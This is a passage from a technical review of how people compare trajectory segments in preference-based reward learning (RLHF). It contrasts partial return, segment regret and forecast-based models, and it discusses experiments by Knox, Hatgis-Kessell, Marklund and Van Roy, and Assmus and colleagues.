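V* is the value of the best possible future, which a volunteer may not know. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, replace it with whatever future she expects. Her score for a segment is its bootstrapped return,

summed reward + V(end),

where V is her own forecast and may be mistaken. There is no start term, so she doesn't compare the segment with anything the agent could have done instead.

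In their example, a robot searches a grid for treasure, and each step gives a reward of −1. In the first segment, the robot moves one step to the left edge, and in the second, it moves two steps right, towards the treasure. Someone who thinks the edge is a dead end prefers the second segment, but someone who thinks a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right prefers the first.

Suppose she believes this but is wrong. If a computer has the real map and assumes that she knows it and compares regret, it will infer that she wants the robot at the left edge for its own sake. If it assumes instead that she compares bootstrapped return, it can attribute her answer to a high forecast of later reward and still learn that she only wants the treasure. Similarly, a chess player prefers segments in which the opponent loses a queen only because she expects this to help her win.

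Marklund and Van Roy also prove a theorem about a person whose preferences between lotteries over infinite trajectories correspond to some reward function. They assume that she prefers one segment to another exactly when she prefers the lottery of futures she imagines after the first to the one she imagines after the second. They also assume she thinks that where a segment ends has no permanent effect on how often each state occurs, which would exclude a crash that ends the drive for good. Under these assumptions, some pair of rewards and forecasts reproduces her ranking of segments, and the rewards in any such pair are enough to determine her preferences between the lotteries.

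The approach works even if people compare regret. If we set the rewards equal to the optimal advantages and every forecast to 0, the bootstrapped return equals the negative of segment regret. This is useful to someone who wants a well-behaved robot, but it means researchers can't tell from a good fit whether people compare with unrealised options, unless they know the rewards beforehand, as Knox and colleagues did in the delivery task.

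Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, use a different forecast. They add to a segment's rewards what the agent would go on to earn if it kept behaving as it does now, plus some error, because people may not know the best policy but can extrapolate from what they see. Suppose a van has earned −2 so far and is four steps from its destination, but its driver tends to wander and would take ten steps to get there. The segment scores −2 − 10 = −12, whereas it would score −2 − 4 = −6 if the forecast assumed perfect driving.

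This formula lies between partial return and segment regret, since it includes what comes after the segment but not what was possible at its start. It is also closer to Pitis's prospects than V* is, because it depends on the agent's own policy, although the viewer has to guess that policy from a short clip.

Assmus and colleagues train agents on such comparisons without first estimating rewards. In simulated robot control and in fine-tuning a language model, their method beat three others in most settings, and its advantage was larger on longer tasks. This is evidence about training methods, and a method can work well even if people don't judge segments quite as its designers assumed.

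### Asking a different question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people compare segments so that their answers would fit whichever formula the computer used. They used the delivery town again and tested three methods, each against a control group.

First, the researchers showed each segment's partial return or regret next to the clip, without telling people to use it. Between 39 and 43 people in each group gave usable answers. Each display moved people's answers towards the matching formula (p < 0.01). Developers couldn't do this in practice, because they would already need to know the rewards.

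The second method taught people to calculate one of the two scores, with ten people in each group. This also worked for both formulas at the same level of significance. When people then applied their training to a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards, it still worked for partial return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret wore people out. They add that people in the control group already fitted the regret formula better than people trained in partial return fitted the partial return formula.

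The third method changed only the question, and each group had nine people. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved answers towards partial return, with a p-value below 0.05. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved answers slightly towards regret, but the change could have been due to chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe these effects as relatively small. They had excluded 33 of the 60 participants for poor comprehension or inattention.

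The effects on the learned rewards were less consistent. Most of the changes helped the computer learn rewards that led to good driving. But training people in partial return made the results worse than in the control group, even though the trained people's answers fitted the formula better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the problems with identifying rewards from partial return.

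These experiments show that people can compare segments in more than one way and that instructions affect which way they choose. They provide less evidence about unrealised options. In the training and question experiments, both segments in a pair started in the same state, so V*(start) cancelled, and people who learned to "follow regret" could have done it by adding a forecast to the rewards. The first experiment did use different starting states, but people who see a number labelled "opportunity cost" may simply pick the segment with the lower number.

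A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. A sensible decision could then end badly, so regret differs from a forecast even if both segments start in the same state. Ten people answered each version of the question. Asking about decision-making didn't significantly move answers towards regret. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did, although that wording was supposed to make people consider where the van ended up. With so few people and the effect appearing for an unintended question, the experiment doesn't settle whether people discount luck when they compare segments.

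Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could collect both kinds of answer on purpose. In one set of comparisons, people would say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and in another they would say that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

### Comparison or forecast?

The original delivery study is still the best evidence on what people do without special instructions. Besides testing the two formulas, Knox and colleagues found the separate weights on the start term, the rewards and the end term that best fitted people's answers. We can compare these weights with those that each theory predicts, setting the weight on rewards to 1.

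| | V*(start) | Summed reward | V*(end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewards plus a forecast | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Segment regret, sign reversed | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| People's answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

The end term counts almost as much as the rewards, so people clearly forecast. They also mark a segment down for starting from a good position, but only about half as much as comparing regret would require. Fitting the weights reduced the error from 0.573 to 0.548, about half the improvement from replacing partial return with regret.

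The weight of about a half may be an average across people who take full account of the starting position and people who ignore it, rather than the weight each person gives it. Difficulty in judging V* alone is unlikely to explain the low weight, since people also had to judge V* at the end of each segment, where the weight is close to 1.

Knox and colleagues also tried a version with no start term when estimating rewards from people's answers. Regret led to driving as good as or better than this version did with every amount of data. This is some support for keeping the start term, but regret also had an advantage with artificial answers, so it is hard to know how much of the result is due to the way people think.

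Even if the start term had full weight, that would not prove that people compare a segment with unrealised options. They may just give the driver credit for progress. A van that starts ten steps from its destination and ends seven steps away has got three steps closer. People can see this by comparing its first and last positions, both of which actually occurred. If the only reward is −1 per step, this progress is exactly V*(end) − V*(start), so the two ways of judging give the same score.

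To tell these ways of judging apart, researchers could show people the van's two moves with the gate beside the road closed and then with it open, each time next to the same segment from another part of town. People who forecast or who reward progress along the road would ignore the gate. Only those who compare the drive with the one the van could have made would rate it lower when the gate was open. Knox and colleagues collected all their human comparisons on a single map, where the best route from each starting point never changed. Their results are good evidence that people consider what lies beyond the end of a segment, but only weak evidence that they compare the segment with what the agent could have done instead.
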